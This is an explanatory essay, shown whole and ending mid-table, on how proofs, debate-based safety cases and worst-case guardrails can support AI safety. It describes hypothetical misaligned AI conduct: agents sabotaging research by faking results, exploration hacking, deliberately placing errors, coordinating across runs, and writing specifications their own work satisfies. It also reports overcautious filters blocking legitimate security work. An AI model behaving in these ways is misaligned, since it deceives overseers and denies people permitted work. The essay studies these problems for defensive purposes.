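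*The Lean Language Reference* warns that a successful proof check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended one. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and assign people the task of managing it.

The checker can also fail, and Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, has had a bug of a kind that can let a false proof through. For proofs that might be malicious, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement, and the tool then builds the proof in isolation, checks it again and confirms that it proves that statement. This protects against an AI that quietly changes the theorem, but not against a mistake in the statement the trusted person wrote.

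### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been trying to put the framework into practice since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

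Part of the plan was to pay a team to train specialised AI for the work. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition to choose the team, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each recent leading model had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general-purpose models would soon gain most of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

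Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme moved the £18 million intended for training into open-source tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI instead.

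The work is starting with cybersecurity. DARPA's project already showed that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and AI is making attacks more dangerous. Results also come faster in computing than in physical industries, as Dalrymple pointed out in 2025. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran on dedicated wires now run over the internet. He also thought proofs would make good training tasks for AI, because a program can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them, while a proof has to cover every case.

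Some of Dickson's objections don't apply to cybersecurity, because much of what the proofs describe is software, but others still do. In the discussion of his essay, one programmer asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database by sending it ordinary requests. A firewall's designers can specify what the firewall must do, but not every way the systems behind it might fail.

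The thesis presents making verified software cheaper as a goal, and doesn't report that the new tools have achieved it. The programme runs until the end of 2027. The mathematical results of late 2026 make the goal more plausible, but unlike a proved theorem, software keeps changing, and engineers may have to repair the proof each time.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The risk formula leads to the same conclusion, because AI can easily make δ very small but can't bring the overall limit below m. Some researchers in the programme are therefore developing ways for people to inspect specifications, with AI pointing out unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Others are studying how a regulator could be sure that a proof describes the system actually in use, a problem Dickson raised about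 DNA machines.

AI can also help write the specifications, but Ammann warned in a 2025 reply against fully automating this work, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then shape the model that everyone else relies on. An AI that wrote both the specification and the proof could choose a specification that its own work already satisfied, and the proof would still pass the checker.

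## How do safety arguments deal with steps that nobody can yet prove?

Formal proofs work best for things people can describe precisely, and the training of a large AI model isn't one of them. A developer can still write out the argument that training will make a model safe, mark the steps that lack support and set researchers to work on them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) does this for one training method. They wrote it at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and when they had no evidence for a step, they left its box in their diagram blank.

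The sketch describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent, slightly better than people at research, to study AI itself. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. In a run of about 12 hours, it does one or two weeks of human work and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results, and nobody notices.

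### Debate between AI systems

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems, usually with help from other AI systems, on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, *debate*, in 2018. One AI answers a question, another attacks the answer, and a person picks the winner, which training then rewards.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent challenges a step that relies on a code library. Their disagreement narrows to which version of the library the company uses, which a person can check without understanding the program.

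Suppose every claim in an argument rests on three smaller claims, down through ten levels. Checking everything would mean checking 3^10 = 59,049 claims at the bottom level, while a debate follows a single path to one of them. The hope is that good debaters head for the weakest point, so that one path shows who would have won if they had explored every path. Similarly, a single game of Go is evidence about which player is stronger, though it covers very few of the possible moves.

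### Four claims

The sketch's argument needs four claims to be true. Parts of each have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Proved | Testable | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can | Good play needs limited computing power, under assumptions | Whether more training still raises the score | Whether the model is holding back strategies that would score well |
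| 2. A model that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors | The best strategy is to answer correctly, under assumptions | Whether human judges decide correctly | Whether real arguments meet the assumptions |
| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Nothing | Whether the company retrains the model often enough | How to keep errors low where retraining would come too late |
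| 4. The company can tolerate the remaining errors | The expected number of errors, given the rate | Whether the isolation and resets work | How many bad actions sabotage would take |

The open part of the first claim concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-scoring strategy to keep training from strengthening it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, such as sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debater is missing. They don't know how to make any of these checks robust, and they call this a major gap.

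They do see an advantage in framing the problem this way. Researchers don't have to define scheming or look for it, only show that the model isn't passing up reward, which is a narrower question. But the answer is useful only if the reward is accurate, because a model that exploits a bad judge isn't passing up reward either.

The second claim therefore depends heavily on the judges. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't, but not when both knew the same things. Some correct judgments may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail. And a debater could change a word's meaning partway through an argument, so that every part looks right but the conclusion is false.

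### Enough training, and a small rate of errors

Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an *asymptotic guarantee*. UK AISI's research agenda defines the term as a proof that a process will meet a specification if it gets enough resources, such as training time, good human data and a large enough network. UK AISI chose this approach because it thinks experiments on current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard.

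The guarantee allows a share of errors, ε. Whether that matters depends on how much a single error can cost. Let L be the most that one decision can lose, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a system that always does what its developers want, the total loss is at most about

L × k × √T + L × ε × T

up to a constant factor. The first term is the cost of learning from mistakes, which shrinks per decision as T grows. The second is the cost of the errors that training never removes.

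Suppose ε is 0.1%, the company retrains every 10 decisions, and there are a million decisions, each worth 1 if it goes well. In a *low-stakes* setting, where an error loses at most 1, the limit is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, or about 1% of the total value. If one error could destroy the whole million, the limit would be 11 billion, which guarantees nothing. In this *high-stakes* setting, retraining after the error doesn't help.

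The same error rate implies much less risk when harm takes several errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. If one bad action is enough for a disaster, 63% of runs will end in disaster, but if it takes ten, only about one run in nine million will.

### Errors that a model can place

That last figure treats errors as accidents. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory does the same, spreading the remaining errors at random over the data, while a sufficiently advanced model could choose where they fall. Over 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 bad actions. A model could behave perfectly in 9,000 of the runs and take ten bad actions in each of the other 1,000. It would then sabotage one run in ten instead of one in nine million, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%. (One in ten is also the most that Markov's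 inequality allows.)

Buhl and colleagues partly anticipate this. They assume that every error has the worst possible effect, as if the agent were as hostile and competent as its training permits. But their argument works only if the error limit holds within each run, so that a run of 1,000 actions could contain only one bad action and sabotage that took ten would be impossible. They rely on continued training to keep the error rate down and on resets between runs to stop one run from building on another. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or might coordinate across runs without communicating because each run uses the same model.

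UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems, says that continued training gives only an average-case bound, not a limit for each run, so single errors can still occur.

The company also debates each finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. Each extra debate adds little if it misses the same flaws as the others, for example because the judges share a bias.

A model can do harm without making errors. If a programming task has thousands of correct solutions, a model could choose one that makes a later attack easier. UK AISI wants methods that force a model to choose at random among acceptable solutions, so that it can't use the choice for its own purposes.

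For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues offer only suggestions. A developer could apply debate to a model's candidate actions before it takes any of them, and generate many candidates so that no single one matters much. They also think it plausible that people miss minor errors more often than severe ones. That would help with accidental errors, but a model making errors deliberately would look for severe ones that people miss.

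### Flaws that neither side can find

Researchers found a weakness in debate by watching people use it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems. She changed the rules to stop several dishonest ways of winning, but then found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

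Such *obfuscated arguments* have a simple mathematical version. Let x be the product of two large prime numbers. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. The honest debater knows this but can only guess which one, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If they repeat this for six rounds, each time splitting the chosen range into ten, the honest debater's chance of guessing right every time is one in a million.

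An earlier form of debate avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in advance. In the programming example, they would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which would lose most of the efficiency that debate was supposed to bring.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims. The *estimator* assigns probabilities to them, including how likely they are to be true together. The prover then picks one whose probability it considers wrong, and the debate moves on to that one. In each round the prover's reward is

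weight × s × (c − p)

Here p is the probability the estimator assigned to the current claim. The prover sets s to +1 to challenge p as too low, −1 to challenge it as too high and 0 to accept it. The protocol draws true-or-false answers to the smaller claims from the estimator's probabilities, then sets c to 1 if those answers support the current claim and 0 if they don't. In the final round, a human judgement replaces c. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

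In the example of the large number, the estimator runs the quick test and gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. It treats exactly one of the ten ranges as containing a factor, with each range equally likely to be the one. Every draw from those probabilities makes the main claim false, so c and p are both 0 and the prover gains nothing. Each range alone has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but the prover can gain from that figure only by identifying the range that does contain one. It can't, so the estimator can win without finding the factor.

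The estimator can also rate sound arguments as doubtful, which is a problem for honest provers. The theorem therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has a probability of at most e of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρe of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Reversing a random quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000, so long deductions are far less stable than conclusions supported by many independent pieces of evidence.

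The other main assumption is that the prover can answer every smaller question its argument raises. For a debate with d levels below the main claim, if each assumption holds on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, the theorem guarantees that the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε at any approximate equilibrium where training settles. At such an equilibrium, neither side can gain much by changing strategy, with the estimator responding to the prover.

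These conditions are demanding. Guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1% requires ε to be 0.02%. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, each assumption may then fail on no more than about one question in 20 million. The proof's upper bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. For ten claims, that factor alone is about a billion. A trained estimator may work at a far smaller size, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

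Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer the first worry by arguing that stability matters for usefulness rather than safety. If no stable argument exists, an honest prover loses, and the method rejects a true answer instead of accepting a false one. The prover's average reward would also fall below a known threshold, so the developers could see that training had failed. This is a strength, because with many safety arguments developers get no warning when the assumptions fail. But the warning depends on the estimator playing well, so exploration hacking by the estimator could hide the problem.

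The first version of the theorem, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. In early 2026, Irving said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that the paper had a flaw and that the problem remained unsolved. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof. A safety case that listed this step as proved in 2025 would have been wrong for months.

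People may also make systematic errors when judging the final claims. UK AISI's researchers suggest assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions, then checking whether an opponent who chose those questions could reverse the answer. If so, the method should report that it is uncertain. This assumes the worst about which questions people get wrong but limits how many there are, and ideally a model's errors would be treated the same way.

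### Theory as a guide to experiments

Human debaters revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments because people can argue at length. Irving said in June 2026 that models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, while human experts can keep going for dozens. A debate experiment that used such models could easily miss the problem.

He told The Cognitive Revolution about an experiment that shows how a good result can mislead. Models debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, and a program checked that their quotations were genuine. Honest debaters still won when the researchers turned off the checking. Without it, nothing in the rules favoured honesty, so the models were probably bad at inventing plausible lies or somewhat inclined to tell the truth. A more capable and less honest model might lie much more successfully.

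Irving's alternative is to "buy the future", which means gathering evidence about a stronger system before anyone builds it. Researchers begin with a mathematical model of that system. In one version, the model is an ordinary program that can also consult a large collection of heuristics, which often give correct answers without reasons. The researchers then either prove, under stated assumptions, that a given oversight method works on the model, or find an obstacle. Next they build a small experiment that contains the obstacle and use it to compare training methods. An AI company could try the more promising method on its own models and tune the details.

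For obfuscated arguments, such an experiment might use two weak models and numbers that they can recognise as composite but can't factor. If standard debate rewarded the lying model and prover-estimator debate didn't, that would be evidence about a failure that stronger models might meet on harder questions. UK AISI proposes other tests of this kind. To test stability, researchers could slightly change a few intermediate answers and see whether the conclusion changes. They could also train a model to practise exploration hacking and see which methods detect it.

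In another proposed test, one team gives a model bad goals, within a fixed computing budget. A second team then applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

### What resists formalisation

Irving expects the case for advanced AI's safety to rest on theories with plausible assumptions, theorems that follow from those assumptions, and experiments that test whether the assumptions seem to hold, with human judgement needed throughout. He doesn't expect a proof that advanced AI is safe, though he worked on automated theorem proving at Google and still does formal verification for fun. He thinks formal methods matter more for making software secure than for alignment.

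Protein folding shows why assumptions are unavoidable. Predicting how a protein folds appears to take a computer exponential time in the worst case, but the AI program AlphaFold often succeeds by using heuristics that work on many real proteins. A theory of advanced AI has to allow for such heuristics, but Irving doubts that any oversight method could work for every possible set of them. Researchers therefore have to decide which sets are realistic, much as Gardiner had to decide which threats were realistic.

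Practice can differ greatly from what a theorem assumes. Irving cites *singular learning theory*, which uses geometry to study how training data shape what a model learns. Some of its theorems describe a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly on each new piece of data. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies the theory to language models, study models that don't learn that way, and they use approximate calculations that stop before the point at which a theorem would guarantee the right answer. The theorems therefore don't guarantee their results, though the results may still be useful.

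### The same results, different conclusions

Testing models directly still requires a theory to connect the results with untested situations. A model that was only a table of stored answers to the test questions would pass the test, but it couldn't answer anything else. A dangerous model that recognised test questions and sent them to a harmless model hidden inside it would look exactly like a harmless model on every test.

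Nobody thinks that current models work like this, but the test results alone don't rule it out, so people must be relying on other beliefs about how models work. People with different beliefs can disagree about what the same clean test results show. A second set of tests doesn't settle the disagreement, because the model could still behave differently on a third. More tests do help people who agree on which alternatives are realistic, because they can look for results that would distinguish those alternatives.

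In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers who rely on tests to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, developers assume, among other things, that the testers have thought of every important way it could do harm, that if it fails the test tasks it would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers have brought out its full abilities. For future models, developers also assume that warning signs will appear early enough for them to stop.

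As with searches for dangerous abilities, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions when the danger is people misusing an AI, but not yet when an AI acts on its own. They also don't see a way to show that warning signs will come early enough. They propose halting development if a developer can't justify its assumptions, so applying their proposal strictly would probably stop work on the most capable systems. A regulator could adopt the disclosure requirement without the halt, but unjustified assumptions would then have no automatic consequence.

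The debate sketch already does much of what they ask. It states its assumptions, lists ways they could fail and identifies which ones have no support. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### Does toy theory transfer to real training?

The main objection to this theoretical work is that real training is too messy for it. Irving himself says hundreds of people at a leading company adjust the data and methods as they go, sometimes after looking through a spreadsheet of examples. Machine learning has advanced for decades mainly through experiments, and he thinks this is why AI companies do so little theory. When asked which results in alignment theory people could already rely on, he offered few and said nobody yet knows whether scalable oversight works.

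One reply is that a theory can be useful without describing every detail. Engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without tracking its atoms, and Irving hopes that some facts about supervision likewise don't depend on a network's exact design. The obfuscated arguments problem supports this idea, because it appeared in debates between people and has a counterpart in pure mathematics. But alignment theory has had little of the long testing that justified the simplified theories in physics.

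Another reply is that experiments may not work as well for safety as they have for capability. If developers make a mistake with capability, they get a weak model, notice and try again. Irving recalls that DeepMind's Go program sometimes seemed superhuman when it played against itself but then lost badly to a person, and the team fixed it. Christiano warned that a mistake in aligning a superintelligent system might be irreversible. This risk is a good reason to want evidence of safety in advance, but it doesn't show that theory can provide it.

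Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is a large bet that it can. It brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, and launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026). Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

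Resolution aims to prove asymptotic guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then move real training closer to the conditions of the theorems. Because its theories will be simplified, it accepts that even a formal proof should always leave room for another experiment. It is also pursuing several approaches, including scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of models' personalities, hoping that one can fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might show whether training can reach the equilibrium that a debate theorem describes.

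Resolution expects AI to do much of the work, including proofs and experiments. Choosing definitions and assumptions is harder to automate, as it is in formal verification. Resolution thinks this may be the hardest part of mathematics, and current AI does it less well than the best researchers.

Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most capable models, and that it may have only two or three years to do so. Some of its staff doubt that this is enough. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces a group that studies basic concepts such as trust and agency. It says this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to efforts to delay superintelligence.

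## What does planning for the worst case cost?

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim measured how much value is lost by planning cautiously. They work in robust optimisation, where researchers look for plans that still work when some of the figures behind them are wrong. In one of their examples, there are 200 items, each with a value and a weight, and the aim is to load the most value within a weight limit of 4,000. Any item's weight may be wrong by up to 10%.

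A planner who assumes that every item is 10% too heavy will never overload, but has to leave valuable items behind. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number, Γ, of weights that may reach their worst values together. The load must then satisfy

(stated weights) + (the Γ largest possible errors among the loaded items) ≤ 4,000

If at most Γ weights are wrong, the load is certainly within the limit. If more are wrong, it will probably still be within the limit, because some items will be lighter than stated. When the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of an overload is at most about

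1 − Φ((Γ − 1) / √200)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. (Γ can be a fraction, which counts part of one error.)

| Γ | Limit on the chance of an overload | Value of the load | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No useful limit | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.6% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 82 | 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.3% |
| 200 | Zero | 5,283 | 5.5% |

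Cutting the chance of an overload to 0.6% costs 1.5% of the value. Removing the last five chances in a billion costs another 2.2%.

The plans in the middle rows lose little because independent errors partly cancel. An opponent who could choose the weights would make every item as heavy as possible, so only the plan in the last row would give any protection. Even that plan loses only 5.5%, because no weight can be far from its stated value. An AI system may face an opponent, and its worst case may be nothing like its normal conditions.

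### Agents that plan for the worst

An AI agent seldom has a list of quantities with known limits on their errors. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is uncertain between whole world models, which here are programs that predict the observations and rewards following from its actions. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. Call this set M. The agent follows the plan π that achieves

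max over π of min over ν in M of V_ν(π)

where V_ν(π) is the expected reward from π if model ν is correct. With β = 0.95, the agent ignores roughly the least likely 5% of its beliefs and assumes the worst about the rest.

An agent like this avoids trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a person. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own pessimistic forecast by more than a random margin, or if the forecast is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero.

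Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program can recognise E without too much computation. Imagine a doomed world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which all reward stops forever. No observation made before E can distinguish the two worlds, so evidence never counts against the doomed world relative to the real one. As long as the doomed world stays in M, the agent will not cause E. If w is the probability that the agent gave the doomed world at the start, the chance that it never causes E for the first time is at least

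1 − (1 − β) / w

Nobody has to describe E in advance, or even know that it is dangerous. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, 99% confidence requires the agent to consider all but a hundred-millionth of its beliefs.

The theorem also covers good events. The agent considers a doomed world in which reward stops as soon as somebody cures a certain disease, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave the first cure to its mentor. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

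Cohen and Hutter describe an idealized agent, whose full calculation nobody could run except with very simple sets of models. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and they give no figure for how long the agent will rely on its mentor. They also cite earlier experiments in which a more extreme pessimism, planning for the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

### A useful action refused

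A *guardrail* checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails that operate when the true theory of the world is unknown. Such a guardrail uses the probability P(τ | D) of each theory τ, given the data D, and the probability P(H | x, τ) that action x causes harm if τ is true.

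One method, which could be called the product rule, relies on the theory with the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ)

The method picks out a theory that is both plausible and alarming. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the true theory started with a probability above zero, then after enough data the chosen theory never understates the harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

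A shortlist rule works even if conditions change over time. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm on the shortlist. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ

P(H | x, true theory) ≤ max over the shortlist of P(H | x, τ)

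for every action at every step.

Suppose an agent proposes to install a security update on a hospital's computers. According to theory A, the update has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. According to theory B, it conflicts with the hospital's equipment, so the chance is 40%. Both theories started with a probability of 50%, and the evidence so far has moved A to 90% and B to 10%. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 5%.

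| Method | Calculation | Estimated harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both theories | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 | 4.1% | Allow |
| Product rule | 0.04 for B beats 0.0009 for A | 40% | Block |
| Shortlist rule, 95% confidence | α just under 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so B stays on the list | 40% | Block |

If A is true, both cautious rules have blocked a useful action that carried a one-in-a-thousand risk, and the hospital remains vulnerable to the attacks that the update would have stopped.

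More evidence can correct this. If each new observation is twice as likely under A as under B, three observations are enough to remove B from the shortlist. Under the product rule it takes six, because B's estimate of harm is 400 times A's. But if installing the update is the only way to tell the theories apart, the guardrail also blocks the evidence that would change the decision. Someone would then have to test the update on a spare machine or override the guardrail.

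Bengio and colleagues saw overcaution in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The agent earned points, but the game exploded if it earned too many at once, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. With α close to zero, where the guarantee is strongest, the shortlist was long and the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The guardrail blocked little when α was close to one, and the agent often died. Between these extremes, the shortlist rule did about as well as averaging over the theories. The researchers list limiting such overcaution as an open problem.

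### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail doesn't protect against harm if the AI estimating that harm has its own goals and understates it. Bengio's group has since taken up this problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts what will happen without trying to influence it. Training never rewards the system for the effects its predictions have on the world. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, plans to use the system to block harmful actions by other AIs.

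Their guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set threshold. If the chance of harm is 1% with silence and 2% with an answer, the log-odds rise by 0.7, so the guardrail would allow the answer at a threshold of 1 but withhold it at 0.5. Harm that would happen anyway doesn't count against the answer, which removes one source of needless refusals.

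The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training score, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, at most one in a million predictors would be dangerous after training. Bengio and colleagues argue, without measuring either number, that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such underestimates. This is a counting argument meant to reassure, and unlike the counting arguments about scheming, it explicitly includes the effect of selection.

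Planning for the worst case would prevent developers from using reinforcement learning to reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, and any ability to act would have to come from separate code. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people or attackers' queries. There is no finished algorithm for turning raw text into labelled claims, so nobody can yet say what the whole system would cost to run.

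*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) predicts a high cost in its response to an earlier version of the proposal, which accepted that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Such a guardrail would probably cost about as much to run as that system, so it's unclear why a developer would use the untrusted system at all. One possible reason is that checking a plan can take less work than inventing it. But the same paper proves that filters weaker than the model they protect can't reliably block every harmful prompt. A developer who wants a worst-case guarantee may therefore have to pay for two systems of similar size.

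### What users pay for safeguards

Developers give up much less when they accept safeguards that fall short of a guarantee. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen conversations for help with things like chemical and biological weapons, following a written list of what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

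Both costs have since fallen sharply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first made the screening more expensive. They had a larger classifier read each answer together with the request, at about 1.5 times the cost of the earlier system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, with a third of the running cost. The small one reads everything and passes on about 10%, so the pair costs

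1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

times as much as running the larger one on everything. In the final version, the first check is a simple formula applied to activations that the main model has already computed, which makes it almost free. The whole system costs less than a fortieth as much as their original larger classifier, and it flags 0.05% of real traffic. If the earlier figure of 23.7% is a fair baseline, the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. It also withstood human attackers better than the versions before it, so in this case the developers didn't have to trade protection for price.

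A filter that flags only 0.05% of conversations still flags 500,000 in every billion. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from an attacker. Even if the filter catches every attack, only 10,000 of those 500,000 flags are correct, and the other 98% fall on people who meant no harm. Any filter for a rare danger has this problem, even if it is accurate by ordinary standards.

The average also doesn't show that some users are affected more than others. Fable apparently flagged Irving's rental contract as a cyberattack, which was a minor nuisance. People who work in computer security had more reason to complain when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology. According to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM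 said that the model refused anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, of the startup Tolmo, said that the system treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and switched him to an older model.

These complaints are from the first day and don't establish a rate, and Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is for a different set of filters. But the complaints suggest that such a filter can also harm safety, because the people it most often blocks include those who fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

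### The accuracy lost to a proof

None of these filters comes with a proof. Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how much a proof adds to the price. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified robustness* is a guarantee that no alteration below a stated size can do this. In one common method, *randomised smoothing*, a program makes thousands of copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p on a noisy copy, no alteration smaller than

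R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. With σ = 0.25, guaranteeing the answer against alterations of size 0.5 requires p to be at least 97.7%.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023). Their classifier was right about 89% of the time without protection. With the noise, it was right on about 83% of unaltered images, and provably right on 71% under any attack up to size 0.5. The certified figure was 49% in Jeremy Cohen and colleagues' *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Here too the loss of accuracy has shrunk, partly because the underlying models improved.

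The guarantee covers only small changes, though. An alteration of size 0.5, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, changes each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 255. When Carlini and colleagues extended the guarantee to size 2, accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 60% and certified accuracy to about 30%. Cropping the picture or putting a sticker on the object would usually far exceed either limit. Full protection reduced the value of the load in Bertsimas and Sim's example by 5.5% because the worst case was mild. Protecting an image classifier against changes that nobody can see reduces its accuracy by a similar share.

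### Delay, diverted effort and competition

A safeguard that takes a year to build may delay whatever good the system would have done, and tests of the system don't measure that loss. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, so roughly 2.5% of them would die during a year's delay. If the chance that superintelligence kills everybody is 10%, waiting a year lengthens average life expectancy only if it brings that chance below about 8%. The delay might achieve that if it produced useful safety research, but not if it produced nothing.

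Research effort is limited too. Suppose one project would halve a 1% risk and another would halve a 10% risk with the same effort. The first project is the better choice only if the disaster it addresses would be more than ten times as bad as the other. A team that always works on the worst imaginable case never makes this comparison. If Steinhardt is right that most worst-case versions of alignment are impossible to solve, the team may also end up without a solution. Formal verification can also be expensive, as seL4 showed, though AI is now making proofs cheaper.

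The most serious indirect effect of planning for the worst case is that a safe system may lose to a cheaper unsafe one. This is why Christiano rejects alignment methods that couldn't compete with ordinary AI. Suppose ten companies build powerful systems, and a disaster at any one of them harms everybody. An unprotected system has a 10% chance of disaster. A strict method would cut this to 0.1% but is so expensive that only two companies use it. A cheaper method cuts it only to 1%, but nine companies use it, so the total risk is lower.

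| Situation | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies use the strict method | 1 − 0.999² × 0.9⁸ | 57% |
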